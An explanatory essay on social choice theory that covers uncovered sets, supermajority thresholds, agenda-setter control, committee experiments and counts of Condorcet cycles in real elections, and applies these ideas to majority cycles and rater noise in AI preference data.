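This applies to AI preference data when developers keep only the majority label for each pair. Those labels can't show whether a covered response is one that every rater likes less than some alternative or one that is some raters' favorite, although the original vote shares sometimes can. In the three-voter legislature, the unanimous vote for z over w would have shown that w was the first kind.

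### The uncovered set in the plane

The 2r bound also implies that every uncovered option is within 4r of the center c. If an option y is more than 4r from c, it loses to c because it is more than 2r farther out. Any option that beats c is within 2r of c, so y is more than 2r farther out than that option too and can't beat it. Ties aside, c therefore beats everything that y beats, so c covers y.

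McKelvey used this bound in *Covering, dominance, and institution-free properties of social change*. Feld, Grofman and several coauthors later reduced it to 3.7r, and in Miller's simulations the edge of the uncovered set was usually 2r to 2.5r from the center. The bound is useful when the yolk is small. For three voters at the corners of an equilateral triangle, excluding options that everyone likes less than some other option already confines the choice to the triangle. The 4r bound rules out nothing more, because it extends twice as far from the center as the voters do.

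In that paper, McKelvey compared three ways of organizing majority rule: competition between two candidates, bargaining in small committees whose members can make agreements, and strategic voting in a legislature whose agenda comes out of the process itself. All three produce outcomes in the uncovered set. The reason is easiest to see with two candidates. If platform x covers platform y, then x beats y and every platform that y would beat, so a candidate who wants to win has no reason to choose y.

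All three involve people who compete, bargain or look ahead. A lone chairperson facing sincere voters can still lead the four-option legislature to w, even though z covers it. Voters who know the whole agenda in advance can prevent this by voting strategically. Feld and colleagues concluded that McKelvey's original theorem matters most in practice when one person controls the agenda without competition.

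AI training on comparisons is closer to the lone chairperson's committee in this respect. Raters pick the better of two responses and normally don't know which comparisons will follow, so their choices alone don't keep the result inside the uncovered set. The training method would have to do that. One possibility is a maximal lottery, which picks an option at random, with the probabilities set so that no other option beats the lottery on average. If each contest counts only as a win or a loss, a maximal lottery uses only uncovered options. Duggan (2011) notes the equivalent result in *Uncovered Sets* for two competing candidates who choose their platforms at random.

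### Ties

So far the argument has mostly assumed that one option wins each contest. Duggan explains that the usual definitions of covering all agree in that case. Ties are common when the number of voters is even or some voters are indifferent, and the definitions can then disagree. Suppose x beats y, y beats z, and x ties with z. One definition requires that everything that beats x also beats y. This is trivially true because nothing beats x, so x covers y. Another definition requires x to beat everything that y beats. Since x only ties with z, x does not cover y by that definition. McKelvey's version requires both conditions.

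*Alternate Definitions of the Covering Relation* (Miller 2006) lists ten definitions and describes a case where the choice among them makes a large difference. A group divides a dollar by majority vote, and each member cares only about their own share. The political scientist Elizabeth Maggie Penn showed that, under McKelvey's definition, the uncovered set contains every division that uses the whole dollar, even one that gives it all to a single member. Under the definition based only on what each option beats, the uncovered set contains just the divisions that give something to more than half of the members. So in purely distributive disputes, McKelvey's definition may rule out only the outcomes that waste part of what is being divided.

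### Requiring a larger majority

A group can also make its decisions more stable by requiring more than a simple majority to replace the current option, because each option then loses to fewer others. The economist Joseph Greenberg proved in 1979 that, in a space with m dimensions, an unbeaten option must exist if the required share of votes is greater than m/(m + 1). The share must be more than two thirds in a plane, more than three quarters in three dimensions, and more than 90 percent in nine. Exactly two thirds isn't enough in a plane because, if voters form three equal camps at the corners of a triangle, then for any option, two of the camps both prefer the same alternative.

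For options that differ in many ways, Greenberg's requirement is close to unanimity. Caplin and Nalebuff found conditions under which 64 percent is enough in any number of dimensions, with the average of all the ideal points as the unbeaten option. Their result restricts how voters are distributed. For example, it holds if the logarithm of the density of ideal points is concave, which roughly means the density has a single peak and no separate clusters. Any line through the average then has at least 1/e of the voters, or about 37 percent, on each side. A rival's supporters are all on one side of such a line, so they are at most about 63 percent of voters. The three camps violate this condition, and two thirds of their voters can defeat the average.

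Caplin and Nalebuff's argument treats the voters as a continuous distribution, and results that rely on this assumption can fail for finite groups of any size. Tovey's *A critique of distributional analysis in the spatial model* (2010) gives examples of such failures but identifies Caplin and Nalebuff's 1988 version of the theorem as a case where accurate predictions about large populations are possible. A particular group may have an unbeaten option even if replacing it takes much less than 64 percent of the vote. In Miller's two examples with 435 voters, one spread out at random and the other in two clusters, an unbeaten option exists if replacing it takes 230 votes, or 53 percent.

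A higher requirement protects more options, including some that a majority would like to replace. Miller warns that this can cause gridlock when voters' preferences change.

Requiring a larger majority also doesn't remove every cycle, even when it guarantees an unbeaten option. In a cycle of k options, a voter with transitive preferences must disagree with at least one of the k majority wins, so the average support for those wins is at most (k − 1)/k. A cycle of three options therefore can't have more than two thirds of the voters behind every win, but a cycle of ten can have 90 percent when ten equal groups rank the options in the same circular order, each starting with a different option. Developers who kept only comparisons on which at least 80 percent of raters agreed would eliminate all cycles of three or four responses, but longer ones could remain.

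## What an agenda setter can obtain

How much a lone agenda setter can obtain depends on how far ahead voters look and how the setter makes proposals. The four-option legislature is small enough to work through each procedure in full.

As before, voter 1 ranks the options z, w, x, y; voter 2 ranks them x, y, z, w; and voter 3 ranks them y, z, w, x. Suppose the current option is z, and the setter, who has no vote, ranks the options w, x, y, z. Every voter prefers z to w, the setter's favorite. By majority, w beats x, x beats y, y beats both z and w, and z beats both w and x.

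### Voters who take each vote as it comes

With sincere voters, the setter can follow the path described earlier and propose y, then x, then w. No other proposals would win in the first two rounds, because only y beats z and only x beats y. But a losing proposal uses up only one round, and the setter can stop once w wins.

### An agenda announced in advance

Now suppose the setter must announce every proposal before the first vote and can't change the list later. Voters who know the list and each other's preferences can work backward from the last vote. In each round, they compare the final outcomes that would follow if the proposal passed or failed, and vote to bring about the one they prefer. Political scientists call this sophisticated or strategic voting.

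The agenda y, x, w now fails, and the setter ends up with y. In the last vote, w would beat x but lose to y. So passing x in the second vote would lead to w, and rejecting it would leave y in place. Voters 2 and 3 prefer y to w, so they reject x, even though x is voter 2's favorite.

The setter does better by proposing x first and y second. If x wins the first vote, it will then beat y, but if z wins, it will lose to y. The first vote is therefore really a choice between x and y. Voters 1 and 2 prefer x, so it passes, and voter 1 helps to remove z even though it is voter 1's favorite option. The setter includes y, which will lose, so that voters can't keep z by rejecting x.

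The setter can't get w with any agenda of this kind. *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (Shepsle and Weingast 1981; journal version 1984) shows that the setter can obtain only options that the starting option doesn't cover. Here z covers w but not x.

To see why w fails, suppose it comes up for a vote against z. For w to survive the rest of the agenda, every later proposal must lead either to w or to x, the only option w beats. Neither of those beats z, so z would survive the same proposals. Voters know this and all prefer z to w, so they keep z. In *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, Banks (1985) derived exact conditions for an option to win under strategic voting with this procedure, which can also rule out some uncovered options.

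Procedural details can strengthen or weaken this protection. Feld and colleagues point out that Anglo-American parliamentary rules normally put the status quo into the last vote. The outcome must then be z or something that beats z, so the setter can get only y. In other legislatures, passing a proposal ends the debate, so the setter can announce votes on w, x and y in that order. If voters rejected both w and x, y would beat z. They would therefore accept x over y, and because they foresee this, they accept w over x in the first vote. Ali and colleagues note that a fixed agenda of this type can reach any option at the end of a path of majority wins, however long the path is.

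### Proposals that respond to each result

Real chairpersons often decide what to propose next after seeing how the last vote went. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the paper this example comes from, analyzes a setter who does this. The setter gains flexibility but loses the ability to make threats, since voters expect the setter to propose whatever suits the setter best when the time comes.

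With one vote left, the setter simply picks the best option that can beat the current one. From z, that is y. From y, it is x. From x, it is w, and from w the setter changes nothing. These results determine what happens with two votes left, and those in turn determine what happens with three:

| Current option | Outcome with one vote left | Outcome with two votes left | Outcome with three votes left |
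|---|---|---|---|
| w | w | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| z | y | x | w |

With z in place and two votes left, the setter can obtain x by proposing y. If y passes, the table gives x as the final outcome. If y fails, z remains with one vote left, which leads to y. A majority prefers x to y, so the proposal passes. The setter can't get w at this point, because voters would compare it with y, and y beats w.

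With three votes left, the setter again proposes y. If it passes, y is the status quo with two votes left, which leads to w. If it fails, z is still the status quo, which leads to x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they pass y. The setter then proposes x in the second round and w in the third. Each time, passing the proposal leads to w and rejecting it leads to x, so voters 1 and 3 support all three proposals.

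The setter makes the same proposals as with sincere voters, and they all pass again, but for different reasons. In the first round, voter 1 supports y over z, even though y is voter 1's last choice and z is the first. In the second round, voter 3 supports x over y, even though x is voter 3's last choice and y is the first. The setter could also propose w immediately, and it would pass because voters would otherwise end up with x.

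All three voters prefer z to w, but they can't keep z by rejecting the earlier proposals. Everyone knows that if z survived until the last round, the setter would propose y, and voters 2 and 3 would accept. To keep z, the voters would need a binding agreement to reject every proposal, including a final one that two of them would like.

### When this power extends to every starting point

Ali and colleagues call a set of options and preferences manipulable if, for every option except the setter's favorite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer. The example is manipulable because the setter and a majority both prefer y to z, x to y, and w to x. Their main theorem applies to any finite list of options where nobody is indifferent between any two. If the number of rounds is at least one less than the number of options, the setter gets their favorite from every starting point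 exactly when the options and preferences are manipulable.

If it isn't, the setter can get stuck. In a variant from Ali and colleagues, x beats both w and z, w beats y, and y beats z. Starting from z, the setter would like to propose w, and then y if voters reject w. But if z were still in place for the last vote, the setter would propose x instead, because x also beats z and the setter prefers it to y. Voters expect this, and a majority prefers x to w, so w fails. A setter who could commit to proposing w and then y would get w, so the setter is worse off for being free to change the agenda.

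With Euclidean preferences, manipulability almost always holds in three or more dimensions. In three dimensions, take any option p other than the setter's ideal point, and consider the plane through p perpendicular to the line from p to that point. A small step within this plane barely increases the distance to the ideal point. If the distance is 10, a step of 0.1 increases it to only 10.0005, and a further step of 0.001 toward the ideal point more than makes up for the increase. So if a majority supports some small step within the plane, the setter can add a tiny step toward the ideal point without losing any of that majority's votes.

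A majority almost always does support one. Within the plane, each voter prefers outcomes closer to the point directly above or below their ideal point. With an odd number of voters, p could be unbeaten in the plane only if these points met Plott's condition, with one at p and the others in pairs on opposite sides of it. The point at p and any pair would then be on one line, so three voters' ideal points and the setter's would lie in a single plane, which almost never happens with four randomly placed points in three dimensions.

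This argument needs at least three dimensions, one more than McKelvey's theorem. In two dimensions, the sideways steps are along a line, and voters' positions on a line always have a median, so at some options no majority wants to step either way. Ali and colleagues show that manipulability fails in a plane whenever the setter's ideal point is outside the smallest convex area that contains all the voters' ideal points. On a line, the setter can't improve on any option between the median voter's ideal point and the setter's own. A setter may therefore benefit from adding an unrelated issue to a proposal, even if that issue is already settled the way the setter wants.

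In three dimensions the setter can succeed even if all the voters want nearly the same thing and the setter wants something far away. This takes a finite but possibly large number of rounds. The setter still reaches the final outcome through one majority win per round, so the previous section's limit of 2r per vote applies here too. If the agenda is fixed and voters are strategic, however, the outcome stays near the starting point when voters largely agree.

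### Taking everything in three votes

The setter needs far fewer rounds when proposals can move money or other benefits between people. Suppose five voters have 20 cents each and the setter has nothing. The setter proposes to take everything from two of the voters. The other three voters, a majority, lose nothing. A second proposal takes the money from two more voters, and a third takes the last 20 cents.

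The same method works for a group of any size. With an odd number of voters, each proposal can take everything from all but a bare majority. Two proposals leave at most one voter with any money, and a third can take whatever remains. Ali and colleagues prove that three rounds are also enough when voters look ahead. Adding transfers makes any collective decision manipulable, including decisions in one or two dimensions. If a proposal needs q votes out of n, the setter needs n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up. Three rounds are still enough under a two-thirds rule, but requiring 90 votes out of 100 raises the number to ten. Requiring a larger majority therefore only slows the setter down, unless some voter has a veto.

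The proof assumes that a voter who is indifferent between two final outcomes always breaks the tie the same way. Ali and colleagues construct a case where voters break ties differently depending on what happened earlier, and where the setter never gets the whole dollar.

### What the setter needs

The setter has to know which option would win each contest. Strategic voters need to know this and the setter's ranking to work backward from the final vote. Ali and colleagues assume that everyone has all this information.

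When voters look ahead, the setter also needs a deadline. Ali and colleagues compare their results with a model by the economists Vincent Anesi and Daniel Seidmann, in which the process continues until the setter stops proposing changes or voters reject a proposal. In the four-option legislature, a setter who has reached w stops. At x, the setter proposes w, and it passes. Voters at y therefore know that accepting x would lead to w. They reject x because they prefer y to w, and the outcome is y. Starting from z, the setter can get nothing better than y.

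A deadline helps the setter because it lets them offer x as a final outcome. Without one, voters know that the setter will replace x with w as soon as possible. Starting from y, the setter gets x with one round, w with any larger finite number of rounds, and only y with unlimited rounds. Ali and colleagues show that, in general, extra rounds never hurt the setter as long as there is a last one. They also show that unlimited rounds are never better for the setter than a single round and can be worse. A setter may therefore want to create a deadline, for example by attaching a proposal to a budget that must pass by a certain date. The deadline can be uncertain at first, as long as everyone learns it while enough rounds remain.

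*One-deviation principle and dynamic voting* (Vartiainen, 2012) also removes the setter. Any majority can replace the current option, and the process ends when no majority wants to continue. Voters judge each change by where it will eventually lead, so they won't follow every path that McKelvey's theorem provides. An option can survive only if it belongs to a set in which each member beats every other option, either directly or by beating another member that beats that option. In the four-option legislature, x, y and z form such a set. No such set can include w, because w doesn't beat z, and it doesn't beat y, which is the only option that beats z.

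### Which model fits raters

Raters normally don't know which comparisons will follow, how other raters will choose, or what the developer will do with the results. Feld and colleagues observe that voters have no real alternative to voting sincerely when a setter reveals proposals one by one. The model of sincere voting therefore fits raters best, but it also assumes that the winner of each comparison becomes the starting point for the next. Whether that holds depends on the training method.

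Under this model, raters lack the protection that Shepsle and Weingast found for voters who know the agenda. The developer also doesn't need a deadline, because raters who can't look ahead won't hold out against later changes. But the developer still needs to know how raters would choose.

Telling raters more about how developers use their choices wouldn't necessarily protect them. In the four-option legislature, a setter who can adapt each proposal gets w whether voters foresee everything or nothing. Looking ahead protects voters only under certain procedures, such as a fixed agenda in which every proposal comes to a vote.

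### Tests with real committees

The first well-known test began in a flying club. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), Plott and Levine describe how the club, a large one to which they both belonged, was to choose a fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier discussions had left a few hundred possible fleets, and members disagreed strongly about them. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda, which they used to test a theory of how agendas influence decisions.

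Their agendas grouped options for adoption or elimination instead of comparing single options in pairs. *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions* (Levine and Plott, 1975), an earlier version of the work, examines how a group's choice depends on that grouping. In Condorcet's three-way cycle, without w, whoever chooses the grouping can make any of the three options win if each voter first supports the group containing their favorite. If the first vote is between x and the pair {y, z}, the pair wins, and y then beats z. If it is between y and {x, z}, the final winner is z. If it is between z and {x, y}, the final winner is x.

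Real voters may judge a group of options differently, for example by avoiding the group that contains their least favorite option. Plott and Levine's theory therefore treats each voter as using one of several decision rules, each with some probability. After the club's vote, they ran laboratory experiments to check whether its decision could have been an accident. They concluded that the decision could not be dismissed as an accident, and that in some circumstances controlling the agenda is enough to control the decision. But they did not know how wide a range of circumstances this covered, and they thought their principles needed improvement.

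Later experiments examined whether voters look ahead. *Results on Sophisticated Voting in an Experimental Setting* notes that theorists commonly assumed strategic voting with little evidence that people do it. In a series of laboratory votes with a simple agenda, the participants' behavior did not support the claim that strategic voting is universal. The protection that Shepsle and Weingast describe may therefore be weaker in practice than in theory, even for voters who know the whole agenda.

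In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy tested whether committee members punish a chair who exploits the agenda. Their committees voted on a known series of separate proposals, each of which could pass or fail, so there was no cycle to exploit and the chair could control only the order. Vote trading favored the early proposals, and chairs chose the order that benefited themselves. Other members punished the chairs only weakly, because they returned favors more often than ordinary members did.

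Ali and colleagues also cite evidence from actual legislatures. Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler found that the chairs of congressional committees have disproportionate influence on policy, and Alexander Fouirnaies found that interest groups give more campaign money to legislators with procedural power. These findings fit the theory, but they don't show that the chairs get their way by exploiting majority cycles. A chair can also gain influence by blocking proposals or trading favors, neither of which requires a cycle.

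## How often cycles appear in committees and elections

In 1981 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why majority rule is so stable. Theory seemed to imply that legislatures would keep replacing one decision with another, yet they usually pass a law and leave it alone for years. Perhaps voters' preferences rarely form cycles, or perhaps cycles are common but something stops groups from moving through them. Researchers can look for cycles in ballots and surveys, but they have to create one in a laboratory to see how people behave when a cycle is known to exist. They do this by assigning preferences to committee members and paying them accordingly.

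### Committees in the laboratory

In Fiorina and Plott's 1978 experiments, five-member committees chose a point in a plane by majority vote, and each member's pay depended on the point chosen. In some series the assigned preferences had a Condorcet winner, and when the pay was high enough to matter, committees ended up close to it. Another series had no Condorcet winner, so majority votes could in principle have led anywhere, but the outcomes still clustered. Fiorina and Plott tested 16 theories of committee choice and rejected 12, and none of the 16 predicted this last series well. They wondered whether "some unidentified theory is waiting to be discovered and used."

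The uncovered set, which Miller proposed two years later, turned out to be a good candidate. For a long time nobody could calculate it except for the simplest groups. *The uncovered set and its applications*, by Bianco, Kam and colleagues, describes how they and others solved this by laying a grid over the plane and having a computer check which points beat every other point in one or two steps. Of the 15 outcomes in Fiorina and Plott's series without a Condorcet winner, 12 were inside the uncovered set and another was just outside.

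The same group of researchers then ran 103 sessions of their own. Pay fell with distance from an assigned ideal point, and voting started from an option that was worse for everyone than some alternative. A randomly chosen member made each proposal, and after each vote the members could decide by majority whether to continue or stop. There were four arrangements of ideal points:

| Committee | Sessions | Outcomes in the uncovered set | Including near misses |
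|---|---|---|---|
| 5 members, large uncovered set | 28 | 28 (100%) | 28 (100%) |
| 5 members, small uncovered set | 28 | 17 (61%) | 21 (75%) |
| 35 members, first arrangement | 25 | 10 (40%) | 16 (64%) |
| 35 members, second arrangement | 22 | 10 (45%) | 13 (59%) |

The perfect score in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because that uncovered set took up 64 percent of the area that is not Pareto-dominated. The second row is better evidence, because the uncovered set took up only 18 percent of that area and 61 percent of the outcomes fell inside it. Bianco and colleagues conclude that majority rule constrains choices to the uncovered set, but this is too strong for the large committees, where more than half of the outcomes fell outside it. Members of the small committees could also exchange unlimited messages, while the experimenters restricted or banned communication among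 the 35 members of the large ones. Still, 101 of the 103 outcomes avoided Pareto-dominated options.

A similar pattern appeared outside the laboratory in 1974, when the US Senate debated federal aid to schools during a fight over busing, the practice of transporting pupils to integrate schools. The Democratic leadership's bill was liberal on both spending and race. Four successful changes produced a version that was much more conservative on race and lay inside the Senate's uncovered set, as estimated from senators' votes. This final version was outside the uncovered set of the Democratic majority alone, which counts against the idea that party leaders dictated the result by controlling the agenda.

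### Counting cycles in ballots

In an election with ranked ballots, anyone with the ballot data can work out every pairwise contest. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, did this for nearly 2,000 real elections and for a large set of polls from a free voting website:

| Collection | Elections or polls | No Condorcet winner | Average options | Average voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 2 (0.4%) | 5 | 70,794 |
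| Scotland | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) | 7 | 5,125 |
| Australia | 328 | 0 | 6 | 48,475 |
| Internet polls | 22,309 | 5,884 (26%) | 9 | 33 |

(The averages for internet polls cover only those that had a Condorcet winner.)

If voters ranked five candidates at random, about a quarter of large elections would have no Condorcet winner. The US elections had five candidates on average, but fewer than one in 200 had no Condorcet winner, so real preferences are far from random.

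The internet polls look much less orderly, but many had only a handful of voters, and a poll can lack a Condorcet winner because of a tie as well as a cycle. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* reports an analysis by Andrew Myers, who runs the polling website. There was a Condorcet winner in 83 percent of nonpolitical polls with at least 10 votes and in 98.8 percent of those with at least 300.

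Both US exceptions were close. In a 2021 Minneapolis city council race with roughly 10,000 voters, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. In a 2022 Oakland school board race, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. According to *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023), the Oakland race was the first documented ranked-choice election that let voters rank every candidate and had no Condorcet winner.

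Cycles seem to be more common when the options are not politicians. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a more varied collection, including sports results that the researchers treated as rankings. Overall, 86 percent of the cases had an option that beat all others, but only 37 percent of the city rankings did. Another 28 percent of the city rankings had an option that tied some contests and lost none. In the remaining third or so, every option lost to at least one other.

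Most national elections don't use ranked ballots, so researchers have to reconstruct preferences from surveys. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, in which about 424,000 people rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. A respondent who rated one party above another counted as preferring it. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle that prevented a Condorcet winner. One of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011, but the cycle disappeared when Barbaro and Kurella weighted the sample to correct for underrepresented groups of voters. They also looked for cycles among parties that lost to the Condorcet winner, and found only five among all possible sets of three, more than 8,000 in total.

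Unlike these surveys, a Danish poll about the preferred prime minister asked people to compare the options in pairs, and it produced a majority cycle. *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001) presents this cycle as the first known in a large electorate. The poll's method is closer to how developers collect AI preference data, but a single poll can't establish whether asking for pairwise choices makes cycles more likely.

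### Why the parties don't cycle

Barbaro and Kurella found only partial support for the obvious explanation, that voters see politics as a single left-right line, where Black's theorem rules out cycles. A party's distance from a respondent on the left-right scale strongly predicted the rating it got. But when they tested how many separate dimensions each election's ratings contained, two were enough in 34 percent of elections, and another 49 percent needed three.

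Voters rarely rank a party in the middle last, and this prevents a cycle. In the Dutch election of 2017, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 respondents to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would have created a cycle. A slightly different sample is less likely to do this than these small margins might suggest, because only one strict ranking favors both reversals, the one with GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last. Just 50 of the 938 respondents held it. Other voters who help to reverse one result either make the other harder to reverse or have no effect on it.

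If preferences are Euclidean, the yolk gives another reason why cycles are rare among a few candidates: an option more than 2r closer to the center always wins. Suppose r is 0.1 and three candidates are at distances 1, 1.5 and 2 from the center. The nearest candidate then beats the other two, and the middle one beats the farthest, whatever directions they are in. In a large electorate with a common center, r is small, so a short list of candidates will seldom contain a cycle. The plane as a whole can still have no Condorcet winner, because it also contains infinitely many options that are not on the ballot but are about as close to the center as the nearest candidate, and some of them beat that candidate.

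### What the counts leave out

The elections in Todd and Volić's collections had five to seven candidates on average, and more options mean more chances for a cycle. Some options are also removed before anyone votes, because parties choose nominees and people who expect to lose often don't run. In the four-option legislature, if nobody had proposed x, y would have beaten both remaining options and the record would show no sign of a cycle.

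Many ballots are also incomplete. According to *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026), about 35 percent of voters rank only one candidate in the median US ranked-choice election with three candidates, excluding races with a dominant favorite. These voters have no influence on the contest between the other two. If everyone voted this way, each pairwise contest would go to the candidate with more first choices, and a cycle would be impossible. But missing rankings can also create cycles. Voters in Minneapolis couldn't rank all five candidates, and complete ballots might have reversed a margin of 15 votes. Missing answers made little difference in the national surveys, where Barbaro and Kurella found cycles about as rarely whether they placed unrated parties last or gave them the median rating.

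Counting ballots cannot show how often cycles appear in a continuous policy space. *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (Ingham 2013) gives the example of an assembly that divides a budget among three programs. There are infinitely many possible divisions, so no survey can ask about every pair. If members prefer compromises to extremes, theory predicts that a Condorcet winner will almost never exist. Whatever the current division, some majority can usually find a trade in which each member gives up a little on a program they care less about and gains on one they care about more.

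Parliaments with disciplined parties can be an exception, because each party votes as a bloc, so the parliament behaves like a few voters with unequal numbers of votes. Bianco and colleagues report that such groups meet a version of Plott's condition fairly often. In their estimates for the Israeli parliament before its 1996 electoral reform, the Labor Party's position was a Condorcet winner.

### Riker, Mackie and Ingham

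The political scientist William Riker drew the most pessimistic conclusion from the voting theorems. In 1980 he called politics "the dismal science" because it had no equilibria to predict. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he argued that if the outcome depends on who controls the agenda, it makes no sense to call it the will of the people. He thought democracy could offer voters only the chance to remove officials through elections.

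Gerry Mackie replied in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that cycles are rare in practice. He reexamined the historical episodes that Riker had presented as cycles and argued that Riker had misread them. He also cited laboratory committees that reached stable decisions as evidence against the theorems.

Ingham rejects both positions. He argues that Mackie confuses a cycle in people's preferences with a group repeatedly changing its choice by following one. The experimenters had deliberately given their committees preferences without a Condorcet winner, so the cycles existed, and the stable outcomes showed only that the committees didn't follow them. Studies of real electorates don't refute the theorem either, since they cover short lists of options. The larger counts published since Ingham wrote have the same limitation.

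Other theorists have suggested that discussion could remove cycles by getting people to see a dispute along one dimension. An experiment by Cynthia Farrar and colleagues found that deliberation brought preferences closer to single-peaked. Ingham objects that the participants already had a Condorcet winner before they started talking, so there was no cycle for deliberation to remove.

Mackie's case is strong for elections with a few established parties or candidates, but it doesn't extend to budgets, tax codes or other choices with many adjustable parts. Riker was wrong to infer that nothing can be predicted without an equilibrium. The committees in the experiments had no Condorcet winner, but their choices still fell mostly in or near a limited region. For each outcome in that region, there was some alternative that a majority preferred, so Riker's doubts about calling any one of them the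 will of the majority remain reasonable.

### Voting on one issue at a time

The rules of a legislature can also create stability, even when the majority preference of its members is full of cycles. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, studied groups that vote on one dimension at a time. The options on each dimension form a line, so with suitable preferences the median position wins. The combination of these medians is called a structure-induced equilibrium because it depends on the rules as well as voters' preferences.

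Majority votes among three voters, A at (0, 2), B at (−1.73, −1) and C at (1.73, −1), could lead anywhere. If they vote first on the horizontal position and then on the vertical position, they choose the median each time, 0 and then −1. No change to one coordinate alone can then win a majority against (0, −1). A and B would both prefer (−0.3, −0.8), but the rules don't allow anyone to propose it because it changes both coordinates.

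This takes away the chairperson's power to lead the group to any outcome, but somebody still has to decide what counts as one issue. If the chairperson defined the issues as position along the line from A to C and distance from that line, the same three voters would choose (0.87, 0.5), the midpoint between A and C. The order of the votes can also matter when voters' preferences on one issue depend on the outcome of another.

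Real legislatures have rules with a similar effect, such as committees with separate subjects and requirements that amendments stay on topic. Bianco and colleagues note, however, that members can usually change these rules by majority vote. A majority that dislikes the outcome may therefore try to change the rules instead.

### From ballots to AI responses

Cycles could be as rare among the few responses that developers sample for one prompt as they are in elections, since those responses are much like the candidates on a ballot. But an election is limited to the listed candidates, while a model can keep generating new responses, including ones that combine features of earlier ones. The low rates in elections therefore can't establish that some response is unbeaten among everything the model could write.

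Developers also often collect only one or a few judgments for each pair, so their data resembles a small internet poll more than a national election. A different handful of raters might produce a different majority, and a cycle may reflect who happened to answer. Most requests also have no clear equivalent of the parties' left-right positions. An answer about a medical symptom can be brief or thorough, and cautious or direct, and raters may disagree about how to weigh these qualities.

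The committee experiments are a weaker guide to training. Committee members made proposals, usually had some chance to talk, and could vote to stop when they were satisfied. Raters normally do none of this. Developers decide which responses to compare and when to stop, so they would have to build any comparable safeguard into the procedure. They could borrow Shepsle's idea and ask raters to judge accuracy, tone and length separately. But a new response usually changes several of these qualities at once, and developers would still choose which qualities to ask about and how much each counts.

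## Whether AI preference data contain cycles

Researchers call three different things "intransitive." One person may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A group may form the same loop by majority even though each member is consistent. An AI judge, a language model that developers ask to pick the better of two responses, may also make inconsistent choices. Only the group's loop is Condorcet's paradox, and the voting theorems are only about that loop. A majority cycle becomes clearer as more people vote, but a loop caused by one person's carelessness may disappear when that person answers the same question tomorrow, so nobody can plan a path through it.

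Checking responses three at a time is enough to find out whether a set contains a majority cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if no contest is tied, any set with a majority cycle also contains a cycle of three. In the four-option legislature, w beats x, x beats y, y beats z, and z beats w. Since y also beats w, the options w, x and y form a shorter cycle. If w had beaten y instead, w, y and z would have formed one. This check requires a result for every pair, and preference datasets often lack many of these results.

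### What chance alone produces

Some cycles would appear even if raters flipped coins. Three responses make three pairs, so there are eight possible combinations of winners, and two of the eight are cycles, one in each direction. Coin flips would therefore make a quarter of all triples cyclic, and would produce at least one cycle in 62.5 percent of sets of four responses and 88 percent of sets of five. A reported rate of cycles is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many responses were in each set.

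Occasional mistakes have a similar effect. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and each comparison independently comes out wrong with probability e. A cycle appears if the comparison of A with C is the only wrong one, or the only right one:

chance of a cycle = e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

If 10 percent of answers are mistakes, 9 percent of triples are cyclic, although nobody's real preferences are.

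The way developers collect labels adds another source of false cycles. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, note that usually at most one person labels each comparison. There is then no majority to observe, only one person's choice. Suppose two thirds of the raters rank three responses x, y, z and the other third rank them z, y, x. The majority relation is perfectly orderly. But if a different randomly chosen rater judges each pair, the three labels form a cycle 22 percent of the time. In Condorcet's example, where three equal groups really do produce a majority cycle, the figure is 33 percent. It takes a lot of raters to tell these populations apart:

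| Raters per pair | Labels form a cycle when the majority relation is orderly | Labels form a cycle when the majority relation is cyclic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 33% |
| 5 | 17% | 50% |
| 25 | 4% | 88% |

These figures assume that developers draw new raters for each pair. If the same odd-sized panel judged all three pairs, the orderly population would never produce a cycle, because most of the panel's members would hold the same one of the two opposite rankings.

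Using the same raters also helps distinguish a divided group from inconsistent individuals. Two-thirds majorities for x over y, y over z and z over x could come from Condorcet's three groups, or from people who have no stable ranking and pick the first of each of these pairs two thirds of the time. Both populations have the same preference matrix. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a more general proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the different types of people in a mixed group, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses. A good test for majority cycles therefore has the same people compare every pair in a triple, and repeats some questions to measure how often people change their answers.

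### What is known about human raters

Most of the evidence on human raters concerns individuals who contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets in which people scored AI responses. The typical annotator, not just a few unreliable ones, routinely gave inconsistent scores for similar prompts. This suggests that a realistic noise rate for human labels is well above zero, but it isn't evidence about majority preferences.

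*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes using triples to check a single annotator's consistency, which takes less work than asking the same question twice. The method assumes that the annotator applies the same fixed criteria throughout. If that assumption fails, a careful annotator can fail the test. For example, an annotator might compare responses on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and pick whichever is better on two of the three. This amounts to a majority vote among the three criteria, so the annotator's choices can form a cycle, as a committee's can.

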